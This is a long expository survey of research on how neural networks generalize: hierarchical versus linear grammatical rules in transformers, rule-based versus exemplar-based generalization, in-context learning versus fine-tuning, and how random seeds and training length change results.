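Sequence-to-sequence transformers did well on tense inflection, but they may not be another exception, because the task doesn't require a hierarchical rule. The subject of every test sentence is its first noun, so a network can score 100% by making the verb agree with the first noun. Two further measurements suggest that the sequence-to-sequence models did this. Their internal computation never became tree-like, and simple classifiers could identify a word's grammatical category from their final layer only 50% of the time, compared with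 99% for the language model. The networks in the 2020 study could have used the same shortcut, so a high score on this task is weaker evidence for a hierarchical rule than a low score is against one.

The most useful result for separating the effects of architecture and training objective comes from Ahuja and colleagues, who trained a two-layer GRU without attention on English questions. It failed to generalize hierarchically when trained as a sequence-to-sequence model, as the GRU without attention had in 2020, but succeeded when trained as a language model. The preference for the linear rule that earlier studies had found in GRUs and transformers therefore depended at least partly on the objective.

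### Two rules in one network

A network that answers 30% of the disambiguating questions correctly might have learned a confused mixture of the hierarchical and linear rules, or it might contain both rules separately. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network without changing the remaining weights. They gave each of the transformer's 48 attention heads (units that each perform their own self-attention) a gate that could switch it off, then trained only the gates, with a penalty for each one left open.

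They pruned one transformer after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30%. When they chose which parts to keep so that the network did well on 100 disambiguating questions, the smaller network followed the hierarchical rule on all the test sentences. When they chose parts that did well on the training data but badly on those 100 questions, the smaller network followed the linear rule every time. Both rules were already present in the whole network, although it followed neither consistently.

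The linear subnetwork first appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of training, even after the whole network came to favour the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights, which suggests that it does not create the rules it finds, even though it selects heads using examples that distinguish the two rules.

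As a stronger check, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, and could no longer find a linear subnetwork with any of 128 pruning settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they could no longer find a hierarchical subnetwork. Without these added examples, the network seems to keep both rules because both fit the training data.

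For unexplained reasons, pruning did not reliably reveal either rule in networks with only one attention head per layer, even though these networks averaged about 70% on the disambiguating questions.

### Is the hierarchical rule simpler?

Moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than finding the main one. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when a network has to predict whole sentences, because a grammar without phrases needs separate rules for many combinations that a hierarchical grammar handles together. To test the idea they compared grammars by their posterior probability, which combines simplicity with fit:

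p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the training data, written as sequences of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The likelihood p(D | G) is the probability that the grammar generates these sequences. The prior p(G) is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules. In the main setting, each additional phrase symbol halves one factor of the prior, and each rule lowers the prior further.

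They wrote one grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and another in which verbs agree with the most recent noun, and kept only the sentence types that both can generate. They added a "flat" grammar that lists the sentences, and a one-state grammar in which any category can follow any other. The table gives log probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types |
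|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical grammar, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38 and has a far lower prior probability, so the hierarchical grammar has the higher posterior probability. With only 12 types, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior probability.

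Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of each kind behaved accordingly. With 120 types, they chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. With 12 types, they did so about half the time, which indicates no preference. A model could also get a perfect score on the main verb by making each verb agree with the first noun, so Ahuja and colleagues checked every verb in the sentence. That shortcut gets every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

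This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two datasets and one task. Even with 12 types, the hierarchical grammar has a higher posterior than the linear one, so the comparison predicts the transformer's lack of preference only because the one-state grammar has a higher posterior than both. The argument also treats learning as a choice of the best grammar for a dataset. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis object, in the study described next, that this doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule so late, or why they never learn it with some random seeds.

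### Fifty seeds and the missing clauses

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that the copying examples largely determine which rule a network learns, even though they were meant only to familiarize networks with clauses attached to the subject. Qin et al. trained the same type of transformer language model for 300,000 steps, with 50 random seeds for each dataset.

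Center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, are important for learning the hierarchical rule. An example is "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues kept the question pairs the same and varied only the copying examples. All 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the copying examples were all right-branching, and also when there were none. When the copying examples were all center-embedded, most seeds learned it.

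A language model has to predict the auxiliary in each statement from the words before it. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes soon after its subject, so knowing which words tend to occur next to each other is enough. In a center-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the subject across the intervening clause, which is easier with a representation of phrases. This also suggests why the training objective matters. A sequence-to-sequence model can copy the auxiliary from the statement, so its objective doesn't require it to predict that word from the subject.

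However, a network can fail to learn the hierarchical rule without learning the linear one. When all the copying examples were right-branching, accuracy was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. When just 1% of them were center-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%, and the networks consistently followed the linear rule. Without any center-embedded examples, the test sentences are probably too unfamiliar for the network to apply either rule, so failure on them is weak evidence of a bias toward either one.

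Mixing the two kinds of sentence made training unstable. The measure of instability was total variation, the average change in accuracy on the disambiguating test set between successive checks, made every 2,000 steps:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Accₜ is the accuracy at check t and |T| is the number of checks. The total variation is about 0.7 percentage points for a run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checks, and 20 percentage points for a run that swings by 20 points at every check, even if both end at the same accuracy.

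In these mixtures, every stable run ended near 0% or near 100%. The intermediate scores came from unstable runs that moved back and forth between the rules. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was stable and perfect in all of them. An average of 75% therefore may not describe a typical network.

Qin and colleagues then varied diversity, which they defined as the number of different grammatical structures among the copying sentences. With center-embedded sentences they found three regimes:

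- With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks memorized. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and guessed on very different ones.
- With roughly 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and the seeds disagreed.
- With 50 or more, nearly all runs settled on the hierarchical rule.

The same three regimes appeared when 99% of the copying sentences were right-branching, except that networks trained on the diverse data learned the linear rule. So the diversity of the data determines whether a network settles on a general rule, and the proportion of center-embedded sentences determines which rule.

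Tense inflection gave a similar result without any copying examples. When only 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. At 50%, most seeds followed the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence.

These results may also explain the failure on speech to children. Yedetore and colleagues report that sentences in this speech average five words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia, which leaves little room for a clause between a subject and its verb. They did not vary the share of such clauses, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

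### What remains of the architecture's effect

Networks seem to learn the hierarchical rule only with the right combination of objective, training time and data. Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence transformers still failed on English questions after 300,000 training steps, so long training is not enough. Murty and colleagues' language models usually failed if training stopped early, so the language-modelling objective is not enough either. Qin and colleagues combined that objective with long training, and every seed still failed when the data lacked center-embedded sentences. Their results also suggest that the long delay before networks learn the rule is not inevitable. They attribute structural grokking to competition between the two kinds of sentence, and report that networks learn one rule directly when the data contain only one kind.

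The finding that transformers generalize linearly therefore holds for small sequence-to-sequence transformers that stop training early, not for the architecture in general. The later successes do not show that transformers have a built-in preference for hierarchy either. Although the question pairs fit both rules, the copying sentences contain evidence that English is hierarchical, so the networks may have learned part of their apparent bias from the dataset used to test for it.

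Architecture still has an effect when other conditions stay the same. With a sequence-to-sequence objective and early stopping, the tree-based GRU passed both tasks and the ordinary GRU failed, although the tree-based GRU also received the correct parse of every sentence. Depth changed how often transformers succeeded. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) tests networks that need no parses. They have a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits clauses inside clauses. After training on plain sentences, some of these networks clearly preferred the hierarchical rule. They also often produced the entire question correctly, which almost none of the recurrent networks in 2018 and 2020 could do.

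All these comparisons use tiny vocabularies or short sentences. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) runs the test on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. For each language, it trains language models on two sets of equal length, one that includes sentences supporting only the hierarchical rule and one with those sentences removed. Comparing the models measures the effect of that evidence while the architecture stays fixed.

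## Do transformers generalize by rule or by similarity to examples?

The hierarchical and linear rules of grammar each pick out an auxiliary by one property of the sentence and ignore everything else. A learner could instead treat a new case like the most similar examples it has seen. Psychologists have found evidence of both strategies in people, and *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts those experiments to test neural networks.

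Rule-based generalization classifies a new case by the fewest features needed to separate the categories. Exemplar-based generalization classifies it by its overall similarity to stored examples, so every feature counts. A learner can fall anywhere between these two extremes, depending on how many features it uses. Which approach is better depends on the problem, because a learner that uses every feature does badly on new combinations of them, while one that applies a simple rule everywhere gets rare exceptions wrong.

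### The partial exposure test

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the test with coloured shapes and made-up names. Green objects are "dax", purple objects are "fep", and shape makes no difference. The learner never sees a green circle in training and has to name one in the test. There are three training sets:

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
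| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

Only partial exposure separates the two strategies. The learner sees a green diamond called a dax, and a purple diamond and a purple circle both called feps, then has to name a green circle. A rule-based learner calls it a dax, because colour alone explains all three names, while shape can't explain why the two diamonds have different names. An exemplar-based learner compares the green circle with each example. The green circle shares its colour with the green diamond, a dax, and its shape with the purple circle, a fep, but has nothing in common with the purple diamond, so the learner is equally likely to give either name.

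The other two conditions are controls. Cue conflict measures feature-level bias, which is a preference for one feature when both predict the label equally well, like the preference for texture over shape. Zero shot checks that the learner can handle a new shape at all. The measure of exemplar-based generalization is the accuracy lost when the purple circle joins the training set:

EvR = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

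A purely rule-based learner has an EvR of 0. An exemplar-based learner with no feature-level bias has an EvR of about 0.5, because its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested EvR on points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, had an EvR of zero, and a model that explicitly computes similarity had a high one. Small fully connected networks fell in between, and wider ones were more exemplar-based. They then trained an LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30% in the partial-exposure condition, which gives an EvR of 0.54.

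Exemplar-based generalization can't fully explain the LSTM's result of 30%, since it predicts 50%. The word "film" is much easier to detect than the sentiment of a review, and in the cue-conflict condition the network followed sentiment only 20% of the time. The result is cleaner for convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces, where EvR was above zero even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn, and did not depend on the network's width or depth. In one case, removing all photographs of blond women from the training set raised a network's accuracy at recognizing blond men as male from 60% to 75%.

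### Information in the weights and in the input

A transformer can take examples from its training (in-weights information) or from its current input (in-context information). Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial exposure test on both in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

The objects in this experiment were lists of 64 random numbers, 32 for each of two features, so neither feature was easier to learn. The first feature could be A or B (purple or green in the earlier example), and the second could be X or W (circle or diamond). The network received AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and the test object was BX. Each input was 12 labelled objects followed by one unlabelled object, whose label the network had to predict.

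To test generalization from in-weights information, Chan and colleagues kept the label of each combination fixed throughout training and made the 12 labelled objects irrelevant, so the network had to store the labels in its weights. In all ten training runs, it always gave BX the label of BW, which is fully rule-based generalization.

To test how the network generalizes from information in its context, the researchers first trained it to learn labels from its input. Each training sequence showed three kinds of object four times each, with newly assigned labels, and ended with an object of one of those kinds. They then gave the trained network sequences containing AX, AW and BW, and tested which label it gave BX. It produced the labels of AX and BW equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. The test sequences also included unrelated objects with a third label, so that the researchers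 could distinguish this result from random guessing.

The two tests differ in the networks' training data as well as in the source of the information. Chan and colleagues argue that the in-context training favours neither strategy, since both solve it. But the last object in those training sequences always matched one of the labelled kinds in both features, so the network could succeed by looking for a complete match and never had to ignore a feature. Its exemplar-based behaviour may therefore come partly from this training.

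Training strongly affects how a network generalizes. In a further experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the architecture and the source of information the same and changed only the training data. They trained a network on partial exposure sequences in which the correct label for BX was always the same as for BW, and they reassigned the objects and labels for each sequence. The network then followed the rule on every new sequence.

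### Pretrained language models

Chan and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on web text. The objects were now phrases such as "a red triangle", the labels were nonsense words, and all the examples were in the model's input. In one version, the examples labelled a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. The simplest rule is to label by colour, which gives "fep".

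A language model may favour colour or shape for other reasons, so the researchers measured this preference separately with a cue-conflict control and found that the model preferred colour. They then measured rule-based generalization as the increase, over the control, in answers that followed the predictive feature. These answers increased whether colour or shape was predictive, so the model was partly rule-based. The increase was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and close to zero in one with 1 billion.

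Size alone does not seem to make in-context generalization more rule-based. Adding layers or attention heads to the transformers trained on random vectors did not have this effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns, which only large models pick up. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by training large models on text without such patterns. They also did not test in-weights generalization in the language models, because that would have required controlling the training data.

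### Arithmetic without the neighbouring examples

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that transformers do arithmetic largely by relying on similar problems from training, which they call case-based reasoning. They test for this by removing examples from the training set. Anyone who knows the procedure for addition can add two numbers they have never seen together, so if a model has learned the rule, its accuracy on a problem should not depend on whether it was trained on similar ones.

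The 10,000 addition problems with two numbers between 0 and 99 can be arranged in a grid, with one number on each axis. Hu and colleagues removed a square of 441 problems around 50 + 50 and trained GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, on the rest. The model correctly answered problems near the edge of the square but failed in the middle. When they instead removed 30% of the problems at random, the model answered all the missing problems correctly, so the failures were not due to a lack of data. The failures disappeared when the sides of the square were only 10 long, and accuracy fell as the square grew.

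Hu and colleagues found similar holes in modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), in base-9 addition and in a simple linear function. The hole remained when they balanced how often each number occurred in training, and also when they extended the range of numbers to 500. Earlier work had found that small transformers trained for a long time on modular addition learn a general method based on trigonometric functions. Hu and colleagues repeated that training with a square removed from the training data, and all five runs had holes.

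Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit. The holes changed shape in a way that suggests the model had learned something more general than whole problems. It failed on 47 + 48, which requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. With the square removed, no training example contained that step. But it succeeded on 42 + 43, even though the removed square contained every problem that adds two numbers in the forties. The model must have learned 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column and used it in the tens column. Hu and colleagues classify this as case-based because the model failed when a step was missing from its training data, but it could equally be described as a rule with a gap in it.

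Larger models gave mixed results. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned (trained further) on base-9 addition, answered 97.5% of the problems in the removed square, compared with nearly 100% after a random split. A pretrained Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters had no clear hole. Hu and colleagues do not accept this as evidence of rule-based reasoning. They suggest that the model might rely on examples other than the neighbouring ones, or might have seen base-9 addition in pretraining, and report that its accuracy fell to 51% on six-digit numbers. This makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because they treat a hole as evidence for it without treating the absence of one as evidence against it. Their next experiment is stronger evidence, because the same model did have a hole when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, which left the rule unchanged.

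### Do the two findings conflict?

Chan and colleagues found that transformers generalize by rule from in-weights information, while Hu and colleagues found that they rely on similar cases. But the two studies use "rule" in different senses. In the partial exposure test, following the rule means ignoring an irrelevant feature. When a model adds two numbers, the answer depends on every digit of both, so using as few features as possible doesn't help. Hu and colleagues test whether a model can answer correctly without particular training examples. Chan and colleagues' transformers also generalized by rule in this sense, since they labelled BX correctly without seeing it in training.

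The difficulty of the rule is a likely reason the results differ. A network can label BX with a simple boundary between A and B, while addition needs a procedure with carrying. The training examples also matter. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers trained on few different integers learn to solve held-out problems tens of thousands of steps after the training problems, but learn both at about the same time when the integers are more varied.

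The holes do not prove that transformers can only work by similarity. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) presents a task in which similarity gives the wrong answer. The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray removed the answer for one of them from the training signal. Changing any single cell of a pattern reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that standard similarity-based methods must get the missing pattern wrong.

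Some small transformers gave the right answer for the missing pattern. They had to predict four steps in a row, with each prediction used as input for the next, so a wrong answer for that pattern led to errors in cells that did count. Success depended on the random seed and on training time. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first.

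This shows what transformers can learn, but it is weak evidence of which solution they tend to learn when the data fit more than one. The visible cells determine the missing answer when there are two or more steps, but not when there is only one. Gray tested the one-step condition on a related task with a more complicated rule, and none of ten transformers recovered the missing answers. Their accuracy of 63% was about what a constant guess would achieve. All ten succeeded when trained on several steps.

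### Four ideal predictors

A network's strategy is easier to identify when researchers can calculate what each strategy would predict. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this with sequences from Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. They generated K chains, each with ten states and its own transition probabilities, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from them.

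They compared the transformer's predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two generalize, using only the sequence in the input. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, the simpler one counts how often each state occurs and favours A, which occurs four times out of seven. The other counts what has followed the current state, A, and favours B, which followed it twice, while C followed it once. Both also correct for short sequences. The other two predictors memorize. One uses counts of each state, and the other uses counts of which state follows which, to work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence. Both then look up that chain's transition probabilities.

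The number of chains determined which predictor the transformer came to resemble. With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorized. Above that number, it switched abruptly to the generalizing predictor that uses pairs, but with up to about 7,000 chains, longer training eventually led it to memorize. Near the lower threshold, the outcome depended on the seed. Among 64 runs with 94 chains, some generalized early and others never did.

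The lower threshold depends on which solution the network learns faster, so the architecture alone does not determine it. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalizing solution without changing the architecture, and it rose about tenfold when they made memorizing easier by giving the network each chain's identity. The upper threshold seems to depend on the architecture, because it reflects how many chains the network can store. In a simplified model of the memorizing solution, removing one layer from the part that looks up the probabilities lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten.

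These results also make it harder to separate in-weights from in-context information. The memorizing solution uses both, identifying a chain from the input and taking its probabilities from the weights. The generalizing solution finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the input and uses the states that followed them to predict the next one. This comparison with examples lets the transformer generalize to chains it has never seen, so exemplar-based generalization should not be equated with memorization.

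### In-context learning against fine-tuning

Chan and colleagues could not compare the two sources of information in a large language model, but later studies did so by giving a model the same data through fine-tuning and in context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and in one test gave it descriptions of fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model had to choose the name that fit a given description. Its accuracy was close to zero because it always preferred names that had appeared in the answer's position in training. With the whole dataset in context, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

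In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms and on a made-up hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, though its advantage was small when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts from the hierarchy, perhaps because other facts in the training set supported the same conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model draw inferences in context and adding them to the fine-tuning data.

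This looks like the reverse of the result from small transformers, which generalized by rule from in-weights information but not from in-context information. But the two tests have little in common, because reversing a fact requires a model to use what it has learned in a new direction, while the partial exposure test requires it to ignore a feature. Gemini had also learned during pretraining how to reason about text in its input.

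In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this prior knowledge by using artificial languages. They gave 18 models strings generated by a grammar, either for fine-tuning or in context, and measured how well each model's probabilities separated new grammatical strings from strings with a single error. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language the models had learned. The two methods did equally well on related languages with altered grammars, but both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

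Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases of in-context learning and fine-tuning directly by correlating their losses on the same strings. A high correlation means that the same strings are easy or hard for both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Replacing a language's symbols while keeping its grammar affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning. As with the letters in base-9 addition, performance depended on how familiar the symbols were as well as on the rule.

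### What the architecture contributes

The same transformer architecture can generalize by rule or by similarity, depending on its training. Chan and colleagues changed in-context generalization from exemplar-based to rule-based by training on different sequences. In a similar result for arithmetic, Hu and colleagues put the rules of addition into the input and trained GPT-3.5 to recite and apply them step by step. After 100 examples with at most five digits, it added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. A statement such as "transformers are exemplar-based in context" therefore describes transformers trained in a particular way.

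Chan and colleagues tested only transformers, so their results can't show whether the tendencies are specific to that architecture. The closest comparison is with Dasgupta and colleagues, who gave fully connected networks a simpler version of the same task, with points in a plane as inputs. Those networks generalized partly by similarity to examples, while the transformers generalized entirely by rule when using information stored in their weights. This hints at an effect of architecture, but the networks also differed in size, training and input.

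Changes to the transformer are better evidence. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) added sine and cosine functions to the attention mechanism, which make repeating patterns easier to represent. They repeated the removed-square test and report that the modified network was less prone to holes than a standard transformer. Gray found that a convolutional network reached 100% on the missing patterns, compared with about 97% for the transformer. Convolution suits that task because it operates locally, and each cell depends only on its neighbours.

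Information about digit position greatly affects how well language models add numbers longer than those in training. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compares several ways of presenting numbers to these models. Most structured formats helped with slightly longer numbers but left much longer ones largely unsolved. Marking each digit's place in its number extended the range much further. The marking contains no procedure for carrying, so the model still had to learn addition from the examples, but it changed how the model applied what it had learned to longer numbers.

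## How much do the random seed and the length of training matter?

In the experiment with Markov chains, some runs of the same transformer generalized early and others never did. Such differences are no surprise when the training data fit more than one rule, because training changes the weights only to reduce the loss. For a classifier, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ is the network's weights, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer for training example i. The sum covers only the n training examples, so two networks that follow different rules but give the same probabilities on those examples have the same loss. The initial weights or the order of the examples can then determine which rule a network learns, and an ordinary test set doesn't show which one it learned.

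### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how large these differences can be. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Between runs, they changed only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. The pretrained weights, which make up nearly all of the network, started the same every time.

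On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs and averaged 19%.

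The seed made little difference on passive sentences. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but no run got more than 4% of such pairs right. The preference for the shortcut on passives is therefore a property of the learner, while on swapped subjects and objects it depends on the run.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (weight settings that no small change can improve) and that a learner with a weak inductive bias is equally likely to reach any of them. On this view, disagreement between seeds is evidence of a weak bias. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that supports the claim about local minima. In that work, the runs that used syntax and the runs that relied on shared words were in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher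 loss between them.

### Real differences and sampling noise

Some differences in test accuracy between seeds don't reflect differences in what the networks learned. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small convolutional network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. To see whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

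The explanation is that the networks' errors were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the observed figure was 21.8%. Accuracy then varies between runs in the way that the share of heads varies between series of coin flips. Subtracting this noise leaves an estimate of the real variance:

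real variance = n/(n − 1) · [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

In this formula, n is the number of test examples and εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The real standard deviation was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed one. But after only four passes through the training data, it was 0.52 points, so part of the agreement between seeds comes from long training.

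Jordan found two exceptions, in fine-tuning the large version of BERT, which is unstable, and in testing on data unlike the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

A disambiguating test set is an extreme case of the second exception, because a network that follows the other rule gets every question wrong. Suppose one run in five follows the linear rule on 10,000 test questions and the rest follow the hierarchical rule. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is then 40 points, whereas independent errors at the same rate would give 0.4 points. Adding test questions does not reduce this variation, so estimating the learner's preference more precisely requires more seeds.

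### How many seeds are enough?

Many experiments use about five seeds. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, took networks already trained on images with captions and fine-tuned them to decide whether two objects in a picture are the same. Only the order of the examples varied between seeds. Their best vision transformer, fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles, had a median accuracy above 96% on three other kinds of object. But one of its five seeds did much worse on all three, as did two of the five for the best convolutional network. The main results table doesn't show these failures because it gives only medians, and a median of five stays high as long as three runs succeed.

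The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how little five seeds establish. If k of n seeds follow a rule, p = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Seeds that follow the rule | Observed share | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
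| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

A network that follows the rule in 4 out of 5 runs might follow it in fewer than half of all runs, or in almost all of them. The intervals for 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 overlap so much that the same-different experiment can't show which of the two networks is more reliable.

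Comparisons between architectures need even more care. Suppose 4 of 5 transformers follow a rule but only 1 of 5 LSTMs does. If the two architectures were equally likely to follow it, Fisher's exact test gives about a 21% chance of a split at least this uneven. With 40 of 50 against 10 of 50, the chance is below one in a million. Giving both architectures the same seed numbers doesn't help. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the starting weights one seed produces in networks of different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

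### When the outcomes fall into two clusters

A mean and a standard deviation describe a distribution well if it has a single peak. If four seeds score 100% on a disambiguating test set and one scores 0%, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 40 points. No run scored near 80%, and one standard deviation above the mean is 120%, which is impossible.

Zhao and colleagues found such a split in the question-formation task. They trained transformer language models with 80 seeds per setting, on data in which 90% of the sentences that help determine the rule were center-embedded. The three-layer models' scores formed one cluster around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The deeper networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed determined which rule. The 50-seed grammar study also found that stable runs end near one rule or the other.

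Clusters can be an artefact of scoring. If an answer counts as correct only when every symbol is right, a small improvement in the network can turn many failures into successes at once. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly, and still found two clusters. Their evidence included Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the distribution of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. By contrast, the losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

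For outcomes like these, a useful report shows every run's score and gives the share of seeds in each cluster, with an uncertainty interval, and the typical performance within it. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for transformers trained to add numbers and tested on longer ones. They separately tracked the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs. With three or more layers, both rose gradually as the networks grew, although the most common score jumped suddenly at one size. With only one run per size, the ability would probably have seemed to become learnable suddenly at that size.

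### Preferences that change during training

The two rules rarely have exactly the same loss. Even after every training answer is correct, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. If the network can be more confident with one rule than with the other, that rule has a slightly lower loss, and the network can eventually switch to it during a long training run. A penalty on large weights can also give one rule a lower loss. In structural grokking, for example, the network switches to the hierarchical rule of grammar late in training, after its ordinary accuracy is already perfect.

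Early stopping, which ends training once performance on ordinary held-out data stops improving, can hide such changes. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) examined its effect on COGS, a task in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas and is then tested on sentences that differ systematically from the training sentences. The original transformers scored 35% on this test. When Csordás and colleagues switched off only early stopping in the original code, accuracy rose to 65%. Their own best model reached 81% after 50,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences was already about 100%, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

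Early stopping can also distort comparisons between architectures. If one architecture learns ordinary sentences sooner, it gets less training, and the effect of that difference can be mistaken for a difference in bias. Choosing the stopping point by loss instead of accuracy may not solve the problem. Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy could rise together on the COGS test sentences, so accuracy was not highest where loss was lowest.

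Longer training can also remove a general solution. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by one character to label. Each kind of character kept its label throughout training, and each sequence included labelled examples of the last character's kind. The network could therefore copy the label from its input or remember it from training. To test for copying, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each sequence.

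The networks first learned to copy and later lost this ability, while the training loss continued to fall. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used the same setting but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked. Networks with more layers also showed the decline. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented it, at least for as long as the experiments ran, and kept the networks from relying on remembered labels.

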